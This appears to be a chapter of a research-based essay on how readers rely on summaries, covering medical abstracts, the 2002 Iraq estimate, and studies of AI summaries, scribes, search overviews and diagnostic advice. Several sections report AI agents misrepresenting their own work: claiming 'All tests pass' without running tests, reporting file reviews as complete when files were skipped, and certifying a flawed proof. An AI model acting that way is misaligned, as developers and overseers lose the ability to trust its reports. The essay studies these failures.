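In medicine, adding a well-designed summary to a report has helped readers understand it and find key information faster. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, puts a "summary of findings" table near the front of its reviews. For each main outcome, the table gives the number of people affected with and without the treatment, and a rating of how certain the evidence is, under a system called GRADE. *Summary-of-Findings Tables in Cochrane Reviews Improved Understanding and Rapid Retrieval of Key Information* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports two small trials in which people received a review with or without the table. In one trial, 93% of those with the table correctly answered a question about the risk without treatment, compared with 44% of those without the table. For the risk with treatment,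 the figures were 87% and 11%. People took about a minute and a half to find the key information with the table, and four minutes without it.

Most people who had only the full review failed to find a number that was in it, so reading the whole document is not fully reliable. The table probably helps because it has a fixed place for information that prose summaries tend to omit. A similar table for the heart monitor would need a row for patients over 65, showing nineteen patients and a very low grade of certainty.

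### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

The best-known case from government is much less clear-cut than the experiments. In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise war, US intelligence agencies gave it a classified estimate of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate opened with about five pages of Key Judgments, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

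The Key Judgments recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and that the Energy Department doubted whether some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for that programme. The detailed arguments came much later in the document, and the bureau's view that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex.

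The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the major Key Judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it, and that the agencies had failed to explain their uncertainty to policymakers. The estimate's problems therefore went beyond its summary. A senator who read all 90 pages would have found more doubt, but the worst weaknesses were in the raw intelligence behind the estimate, which few legislators could have examined.

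The number of members of Congress who read past the summary is disputed. Priest (2004), in the *Washington Post* article *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Criticized*, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had done so, according to congressional aides responsible for the classified copies. More senators than that later claimed to have read the full report. The aides may have missed some readers, and once the war had become unpopular, senators had an obvious motive to say they had read it. Others had received briefings, which are also a kind of summary.

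It is also unclear whether more reading would have changed the vote. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the estimate and voted against the war, but he also knew far more about the subject than most of his colleagues. The case does show that very high stakes do not guarantee that people will read past the summary. However, reading the estimate took more effort than its 90 pages suggest, because legislators had to go to a secure room to do it.

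### What carries over to AI reports

The findings about readers seem likely to apply to AI-generated reports too. The internists stopped at abstracts because they had only 4.4 hours a week for reading, and an official with forty files waiting is short of time whether a person or an AI wrote the report. Nothing in the privacy experiment depended on a person having written the notice.

The error rates found in abstracts may not apply to AI summaries. Khanpara and Prakash trace spin to researchers' careers, funding and reputations, which push abstracts in a predictable direction, so an experienced doctor can learn to discount enthusiasm about a new treatment. An AI system has no career or funding to protect, so its summaries may be wrong more or less often than abstracts are, and in different directions.

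A human author can also be held to account. If the official has a question about older patients, she can write to the trial's lead investigator, who knows how the trial went and would damage his reputation by misleading her. The AI tool can answer the same question in seconds, but it may draw on the same notes that left out the age limit, and it has no reputation to protect.

The internists had some reason to trust editors, because other people had read each paper before they did. Thousands more would read it afterwards, and any of them could write to the journal about a misleading abstract. A report generated for one official may never have another reader, so if she misses an error, probably no one else will catch it.

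AI reports could be safer in one respect, because many AI tools now link a sentence in the summary to the evidence behind it. The internists had no such link from the abstract to the tables. Readers might check more when checking takes only a click. But the layered privacy notices also linked to the full policy, and that doesn't seem to have helped much.

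## Comparing AI summaries with the material beneath them

Researchers can estimate how often AI summaries mislead by comparing them with their source material and counting what is missing or wrong. This method doesn't involve observing readers, so it can't show how many people stop at the summary. It does help estimate q in the reading rule, the chance that the summary misleads the reader on a point that matters to her.

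### Links that open and claims that fail

A source link protects the reader only if the source supports the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models on this. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software then opened every link, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim.

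| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the last measure, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models have fixed the problem.

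These figures probably make the reports look less accurate than they were. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including unrelated ones. A score of 48% therefore means that someone who followed the links in a GPT-5.4 report would fail to find clear support for about half the claims, not that half the claims were false.

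The health official who clicks from page 34 to the heart monitor trial will almost certainly land on a real paper about the right device. She may take that as confirmation without looking for the sentence she came to check. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links could create false trust in this way, although they did not test any readers.

When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that a model with more pages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page. More searching may also lead to sentences that draw on several pages at once, so that no single page supports the whole sentence. On either explanation, a long list of searches is a poor reason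 to skip checking claims against their sources.

### Findings that lose their limits

"Safe in adults" is a broader claim than the heart monitor trial supports. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. For example, a statement that a drug worked in the patients studied might become a statement that the drug works.

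Most of the models broadened findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of their summaries. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high for AI summaries as for human-written ones.

All of these models are now out of date, but the newer ones in the test tended to do worse than the older ones. A broader claim isn't always a mistake, since doctors have to apply trial results to patients who weren't in the trials. But the reader can't tell whether someone judged the broader claim to be reasonable or the qualifier was just left out.

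### Summaries of patients' records

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego tested an AI tool that summarized patients' charts inside the hospital's record system. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) categorizes their written comments on 147 summaries. Forty-six comments were about missing information and five were about fabricated or erroneous information. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this appeared in a note the tool had summarized. Another described a "severe" narrowing of the aortic valve as moderate.

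The numbers are counts of complaints, not error rates, because the physicians wrote down what they noticed and nobody checked each chart for what they had missed. The physicians also made 71 positive comments. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. Twenty-seven comments concerned such technical limits, and one physician reported that the tool could take in only two notes.

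GPT-4 did much better on shorter records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British primary care doctors wrote 70 simulated records, each covering ten consultations. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarized every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors then rated both summaries against the full record.

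The raters judged GPT-4's summaries less likely than the doctors' to omit important information. The two were about equally accurate, with 11 inaccuracies noted in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. The raters still slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10. One reason may be that GPT-4 included more unnecessary detail. In 92% of ratings, the rater agreed that the doctor's summary had no superfluous information, compared with 41% for GPT-4. A summary that includes more material will omit fewer important points, but the reader then has to find them among the rest.

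The ratings weren't really blind, because the raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90% of the time. They were also the seven doctors who had written the records and the competing summaries. Even so, the study is a reminder that the alternative to an AI summary may be a hurried human one with gaps of its own. The doctors took a median of seven minutes just to read a record, while GPT-4 produced a summary in 16 seconds.

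### How the error rate depends on who counts

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, so the note can be checked against the conversation it summarizes. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Then Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each suspected error, and GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements.

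At least one error remained in 31% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examination findings after telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In another case, the clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe recorded half that dose. Some of the errors might not occur in a real clinic, because the scribes had no access to patient records. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure falls to 25%.

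Opus 5 then reviewed 1,295 of the possible errors twice, with the same evidence and settings but a different standard of proof. In one review, it was instructed to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to, and in the other, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

| | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors confirmed | 9% | 79% |
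| Notes with at least one confirmed error | 28% | 97% |

Fox and colleagues do not treat either result as the true rate. Two clinicians who checked samples of the confirmed errors upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine, which puts them closer to the lenient standard. Clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a researcher flags, and the samples can't rule that out.

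No one can use an error rate from a study like this directly as q. The lenient count includes text under the wrong heading, which would rarely change a decision. The strict count excludes some omissions of facts that a doctor would have wanted to know. For the official, q depends on whether the error concerns the patients who will wear the monitor, and neither standard accounts for that.

Omissions made up 23% of the errors in the main count, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits, most of them of commercial scribes. A stricter or looser standard doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because omissions made up 22% to 34% of errors under all four standards the researchers compared. Part of the gap may come from how each study calculated its rate. One earlier pilot counted notes instead of errors and found omissions in 18% of notes, close to the 15% of notes in this census.

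### What coding agents leave out of their closing messages

When a coding agent finishes a task, the developer usually gets a short message about what it did. A log beneath the message lists every file the agent opened, changed or ran. The software records this log automatically, so the developer can use it to check the message independently.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in a collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounted for 83% of the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing message made four claims. For each session the researchers calculated

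omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to ÷ all actions)

The mean was 0.906, so the messages referred to about one action in eleven.

Most of this omission is unavoidable. Each claim could match only one action, so even an honest message with four claims about 59 actions would score at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A message that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. Developers also rarely need to know about every file an agent opened, so most of these gaps don't leave out information that bears on a decision.

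A second measure, recoverability, has the same limitation. The researchers gave the closing message to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than to human readers, and asked it to list the types of action the message implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of the list that was correct with the share of the log that it covered. The mean score was 0.20, but even a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

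Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code, so a developer could hardly have used a sparse message as a warning that the work needed correcting.

The researchers also tried to measure how many of the claims were true, but their method failed. They had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, not running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the real share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's estimate of 35%. The omission measure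 is safer because a lenient model could only undercount omissions.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and the further they departed from a plan, the more their messages resembled the plan instead of the log. If a research tool planned to examine the monitor's results by age group but never did, its closing message might still read as though it had.

### Reviews that agents wrongly reported as complete

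An agent can harmlessly skip a file if it doesn't imply that it read everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents report such gaps. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review collections of 100 to 519 files and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one of its distinctive lines reached the agent.

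The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They reported these incomplete reviews as follows:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A complete review | 409 | 53% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 28% |
| That the review was incomplete | 152 | 20% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was partial.

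These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But all the files fitted within the models' limits, so the agents could have read them.

Opening every file isn't enough either. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign off. They give no failure rate. In the runs where the model certified the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. A log would still show that the agent had opened the right file, just as it would show that the official had opened the trial when she checked the wrong table.

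### How a caveat disappears between layers

Page 1 may be the third compression of the trial, after the subagent's notes and the body of the report. Suppose each step keeps the age limit with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches the summary is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The reader of page 1 misses the limit almost half the time, even though each step looks fairly reliable. For 90% of caveats to remain after all three steps, each step would have to keep about 96.5% of the caveats that reach it.

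When the summary on page 1 omits the age limit, the official has only a 26% chance of finding it in the body on page 34. The limit reaches the body with a probability of 0.64, and the last step, from body to summary, drops it in a fifth of those cases, or 0.128 overall. It is missing from the summary in 0.488 of all cases, and 0.128 ÷ 0.488 is about 26%. In the other 74% of cases where the summary omits the limit, the official would have to open the trial.

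That result depends on where the losses happen. The last step may lose the most, since it condenses many pages into one. The steps may not be independent either, because the same model often does all three and might consistently keep some kinds of caveat and drop others.

| Assumption | Caveat reaches the summary | If it doesn't, the body has it |
|---|---|---|
| Each step keeps 80%, independently | 51% | 26% |
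| The steps keep 95%, 95% and 57%, independently | 51% | 80% |
| Every step keeps the same 80% of caveats and drops the rest | 80% | 0% |

More caveats survive in the last row, but readers can't find the missing ones in the body because they all disappeared at the first step.

All these probabilities are invented, and none of the studies above followed a single fact through several layers. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Smyth and colleagues that either required or prohibited subagents, using six Claude and GPT models and 600 runs for each condition. With subagents, the agents read 87% of the distinctive lines and reported 70% of the planted defects, compared with 67% and 50% without them. The added layer improved the reviews because the main agent and its subagents together read more of the source material.

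But with subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap rose from 81% to 94%. The rise came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models hid nearly all their gaps with or without subagents. Far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents, so the share of all runs that misled the reader still fell, from 46% to about 31%. One plausible reason for the hidden gaps is that the lead agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation, which the study quotes, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

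### Why a missing fact is harder to find than a false one

The studies disagree about whether AI summaries contain more omissions or more false statements.

| Study | System and date of testing | What the study counted | Missing | False or invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, Aug–Sep 2024 | Physicians' comments | 46 | 5 |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, Jun and Aug 2026 | Confirmed errors | 143 | 388 |
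| Smyth and colleagues | 12 models, 2026 | Misleading reports of incomplete reviews | 213 | 409 |

The methods explain some of this. Smyth and colleagues asked each agent to describe the scope of its review, which encouraged false answers from agents that might otherwise have left the subject out. In the scribe census, a reviewer could dismiss a suspected omission by arguing that the fact didn't belong in the note. The panel confirmed 25% of suspected fabrications but only 6% of suspected omissions.

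That difference also explains why readers may struggle to notice omissions, which leave them nothing to look up. To notice that the age limit is missing, the official has to read the body and perhaps the sources, recognise that the limit is important, and remember that page 1 didn't mention it. Checking ten statements in a summary at two minutes each takes 20 minutes however long the report is, but looking for omissions takes more time as the report and its sources get longer.

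AI reviewers have the same difficulty even when given both texts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate clinical notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one false detail added. They gave a GPT-family model the consultation transcript and one version of the note at a time, and tested eight ways of asking it to judge the note. For false details, the model rated the flawed copy below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Two of the eight methods gave a similar pattern with a Gemini model.

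Rewording the question "is anything missing?" and asking it eight times helped little. The methods that worked better replaced this open question with specific ones, making the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The best of these methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the accurate ones.

Repetition made the task harder. About a third of the facts in the accurate notes appeared in more than one place, and even the better methods failed when the researchers removed a fact from its proper section but left a mention elsewhere. Facts also recur in layered reports. An age limit might be missing from the section on safety while a passing reference to "younger patients" remains in the section on cost, where a reader interested in safety would be unlikely to look.

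People may be worse at finding omissions than false statements, but this is less certain. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they didn't measure this. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

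Those physicians read short messages about familiar medical problems, so they already knew roughly what a good message should contain. An administrator who has never assessed an implant would have to read the full report to learn that age matters, because the summary doesn't mention it.

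## Experiments with general readers

Researchers have tested how AI summaries affect members of the public, mostly with summaries of product reviews or search results. These summaries were about 100 words long and the stakes were low, but each one came before the material it summarized, like page 1 of the heart monitor report.

### A summary and the reviews beneath it

Many Amazon product pages show an AI-written review summary that begins "Customers say". In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to compare the influence of a summary with that of the reviews themselves. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and analysed the answers of 278 American adults.

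Each participant imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw Amazon's title, picture and description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally whichever of the two they had not yet seen. After each of these three stages, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. Participants were randomly assigned to see either the summary or the reviews first, and the order stayed the same for all four products.

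The researchers took Amazon's summaries from April and May 2025 and edited them by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. For example, the camera's autofocus was "fast" in the positive version and "slow" in the negative one. The positive reviews had four or five stars, and the negative reviews had one or two. Every participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews, so the two contradicted each other for half of the products.

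The stages let the researchers measure the effect of each source separately:

influence = rating after the source − rating before it

directional influence = influence × valence

Valence is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. If someone rates the camera 4, reads a negative summary and lowers her rating to 2, the influence is −2 and the directional influence is +2. A positive directional influence always means her rating moved towards what she had just read.

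On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points and purchase intent 0.61 points in the direction of the summary. About half of the ratings did not change, so those that did moved by roughly 1.3 points on average.

### When the summary comes first

The summary had much more effect on people who had not yet read the reviews. The figures below are for a participant whose previous rating was average, and follow from the coefficients that Wang and colleagues report.

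| Shift in attitude towards the summary (points) | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| Summary after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The shift was 0.89 points when the summary came first and 0.39 when it came second, averaged over positive and negative versions. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so the summary's smaller effect in second place can't be due only to readers having already learned something about the product.

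Negative summaries also changed people's ratings more than positive ones did. Part of that gap may come from the rating scale. Participants had just read Amazon's sales description of the product, and anyone who had already rated it 4 could raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three. The analysis adjusted for earlier ratings, but on the assumption that they had the same effect for both kinds of summary.

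An AI research tool puts its summary on page 1, where this experiment suggests it has the most influence. "Safe in adults" is a favourable summary, and favourable summaries changed participants' opinions least. But the official may have no earlier opinion of the monitor, so the summary could influence them more than it would a shopper who has already read the sales pitch.

Wang and colleagues found that when the summary clashed with the reviews, people sided with the reviews, contrary to the team's prediction. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." A clash raised the reviews' influence on attitudes by 0.67 points and the summary's by less than 0.1.

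This result offers some hope that the lower layers will correct the top one, but these clashes were hard to miss. One negative camera review came from a photographer whose shutter had jammed in the middle of a shoot. The words "under 65" on page 34 contradict page 1 much less obviously. The reviews also came from customers, whereas the same AI system wrote both page 1 and page 34. An official who trusts people over AI would have to consult the trial itself.

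Participants still felt they had enough information to decide in 81% of the cases where the two sources blatantly contradicted each other, compared with 89% of the cases where the sources agreed.

### Influence that readers did not notice

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but by the researchers' measure, the summary had influenced them more than the reviews had in about 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance", and suggest that people can be sceptical of AI summaries without realising how much the summaries have affected them.

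The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and their measure tends to favour whichever source came first. Suppose someone reads a negative summary and lowers her rating from 4 to 2, then reads equally negative reviews and stays at 2. The whole change is counted as the summary's effect, although the reviews may be what convinced her, so she could be right to rank the reviews as more helpful.

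The figures are also hard to reconcile. In about 28% of cases in a separate breakdown, the summary had influenced people more but they preferred the reviews. The rankings imply that people correctly put the summary first in another 10%, so the summary would have had the larger influence in about 38% of cases. The two calculations may treat ties differently.

If people underestimate how much summaries affect them, officials who are surveyed about their reliance on summaries will understate it. An official could sincerely report that she had based her decision on the body of the report when she had already made up her mind from the summary on page 1.

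### Summaries that leave out one side

In April 2025, Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew solely on the listed results, so it differed from them mainly in what it left out.

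| Shift towards the summary's side, compared with no summary (six-point scales) | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The one-sided summary shifted opinions even though the missing side was on the same screen. People who saw a summary spent about as long on the page as people who did not, although they had more text to read. They probably paid less attention to the results, but the researchers did not track where anyone looked.

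The summary's position mattered less than in the shopping experiment. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, and only the difference for harms was clear on its own. The move did not detectably change intentions or policy support. Participants could read the page in any order, so some may have read a summary in the middle first. Wang and colleagues controlled the order and found that it also changed how likely people were to buy.

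The benefits-only summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. That would put an administrator at greater risk than a cardiologist. But the harms-only summaries changed attitudes about equally regardless of how much people said they knew. Participants also rated their own knowledge after seeing the page, which may have affected their ratings.

A summary can also give a false picture of a disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on social media debates from *Narratives and Perspectives*, a paper by Govers, Sew and colleagues published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. AI summaries led people to see polarised threads as balanced, while showing what percentage of commenters agreed with each other made people conform more to the majority view. A summary of a dispute among cardiologists might mislead an official in either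 of these ways.

### How often people open the sources

The shopping experiment showed every participant both the summary and the reviews, so it measured how much a summary influences people who also see the reviews. It can't show how many would have opened the reviews themselves. This matters a great deal for the finding that people sided with the reviews, because a shopper who stops at the summary never learns that the reviews disagree. The search experiment by Xu and colleagues has the same limit, since its results did not open when clicked.

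Records of ordinary web browsing come closer to answering that second question. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports on the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview, Google's AI summary. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

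These data are observational, since Google, not the researchers, determined which searches got an overview. It tended to show one for longer searches and for questions. Someone who asks when a museum opens may not need to click on anything, with or without an AI summary. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits, but searches can differ in other ways. The team also collected the result pages in April, weeks after the browsing, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data. The team recorded at most three cited sources per overview, so it could have missed some clicks on other sources.

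A newer experiment largely solves the problem of determining cause. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension and used Google as usual for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group and hid the AI overviews from another, closing the gap so that the page looked normal. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

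When Google produced an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those who couldn't. The share of searches with no click to an outside website was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report slightly larger effects from the same trial and add that links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

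The overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. There, people clicked 0.32 times per search with the overview and 0.60 times without it. When the overview appeared lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. This resembles the placement effect in the shopping experiment, but Google chose the positions, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of search for which Google puts an overview at the top.

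Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought its information was or how easily they found it. The trial did not check whether the answers people came away with were right, and someone misled by an overview would often have no reason to be dissatisfied. These ratings therefore don't show whether the extra clicks were a waste of time. The trial is strong evidence that summaries increase reliance, but it provides little evidence about whether people over-rely on them.

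### Readers who kept opening articles

A summary does not always keep people from the sources. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Some saw ordinary search results, while others saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that linked to up to five of the newspaper's articles.

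Clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on the cited articles rose by 14 points. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups. People with AI answers read 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they read 6% more articles in total.

Google users hardly ever opened a cited source, while *Post* readers did so quite often, probably because people go to a newspaper's website to read articles and many people go to Google to look up a fact. The official might behave like either group, depending on whether she wants to understand the monitor or just needs something to cite on the approval form. Even when readers open an article, they may not be checking a claim. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may also click for more detail, and their data can't separate the two motives.

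People also come to academic search for the sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) watched 30 social scientists and students look for papers and datasets in September 2025. Each did one ten-minute search with a GPT-4o mini summary of the top five results and one without. The researchers had predicted that the summaries would reduce workload and increase the search engine's perceived usefulness, satisfaction with the search and confidence in choosing what to read. All four differences went in the predicted direction, but none was statistically significant.

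Participants opened an average of 3.8 results with the summary and 4.7 without it, a difference that chance could explain. With only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The page displayed about half of each summary, and people clicked to see the rest only about once per search. Several participants distrusted the summaries, and one thought them redundant because she would have to check them anyway. The researchers tested ten summaries by the same model and found only five fully correct.

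Schott and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2025), in which Google's overviews attracted attention but did not change how often people clicked. This conflicts with the result of the browser experiment. That experiment was far larger and recorded people's own searches over two weeks, so it is the better guide to everyday use of Google, though not necessarily to research.

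### What people learn from a summary

People who stop at the summary may also understand less of the subject. Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from web links in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Participants then wrote advice on the topic for someone else. Those who used AI summaries felt they had learned less deeply, and they wrote sparser and less original advice, which other people were less inclined to follow. Participants reported shallower knowledge even when the summaries came with web links.

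Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work of finding and combining sources, which a summary does for the reader. Someone who has looked through several sources on heart monitors may have noticed that trials often include few old people, so she would wonder about the age limit when she read "safe in adults". However, short, unoriginal advice can still be correct, and making a sound decision about one device, as the official must, is a different task from writing good general advice.

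### From shoppers and searchers to officials

These participants had no duty to anyone, and a person who buys the wrong garbage bags for an imaginary friend loses nothing. In the terms of the reading rule, L is close to zero, so stopping at the summary is sensible. The shopping experiment also had no right answers, so the researchers could not have counted it as a mistake when a participant followed a negative summary of the camera.

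The official has more at stake than these participants and probably less time. The experiments can't show which difference matters more, because none of them varied the stakes or the deadline. Schott and colleagues limited each search to ten minutes, but the limit applied whether or not participants had summaries, so its effect is unknown.

The click rates are the riskiest figures to apply to her. They differ greatly even between Google and a newspaper's website, and a 1% click rate among people looking up everyday facts can't be used to estimate how often a health authority opens the trial behind a safety claim.

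The effect of reading the summary first seems more likely to carry over, since it appeared with different materials and in two separate samples. High stakes may not remove it, because a conscientious official who reads all 60 pages still reads page 1 before page 34 unless she deliberately starts with the body. Knowledge of the subject could protect her, but most of these participants lacked it. Experiments with doctors and investors can test whether it does, because their participants judge the kind of material they handle at work.

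## Experiments with doctors and investors

Researchers have given AI text, some of it wrong or selective, to practicing doctors and to investors with their own money at stake, then measured what they did next.

The experiments with doctors mostly test advice. The AI proposes a diagnosis or drafts a reply, and the doctor has the facts of the case in front of her. The experiments with investors test summaries, which the investor may read instead of the original documents. For the health official, "safe in adults" is partly a summary and partly advice, since it condenses a trial and is close to a recommendation to approve the monitor.

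### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference works, or both. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

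Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

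These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in correct diagnoses came entirely from the other three cases, where the gap was about 29 points. The medical digest NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who did, their rate of correct diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 41 points lower than it would have been with sound advice.

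The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. Doctors working alone might also have scored 73%, in which case the flawed advice would have left them no worse off than no advice. The trial does measure the difference between a good page 1 and a bad one, which is what the official faces once she has decided to use the tool.

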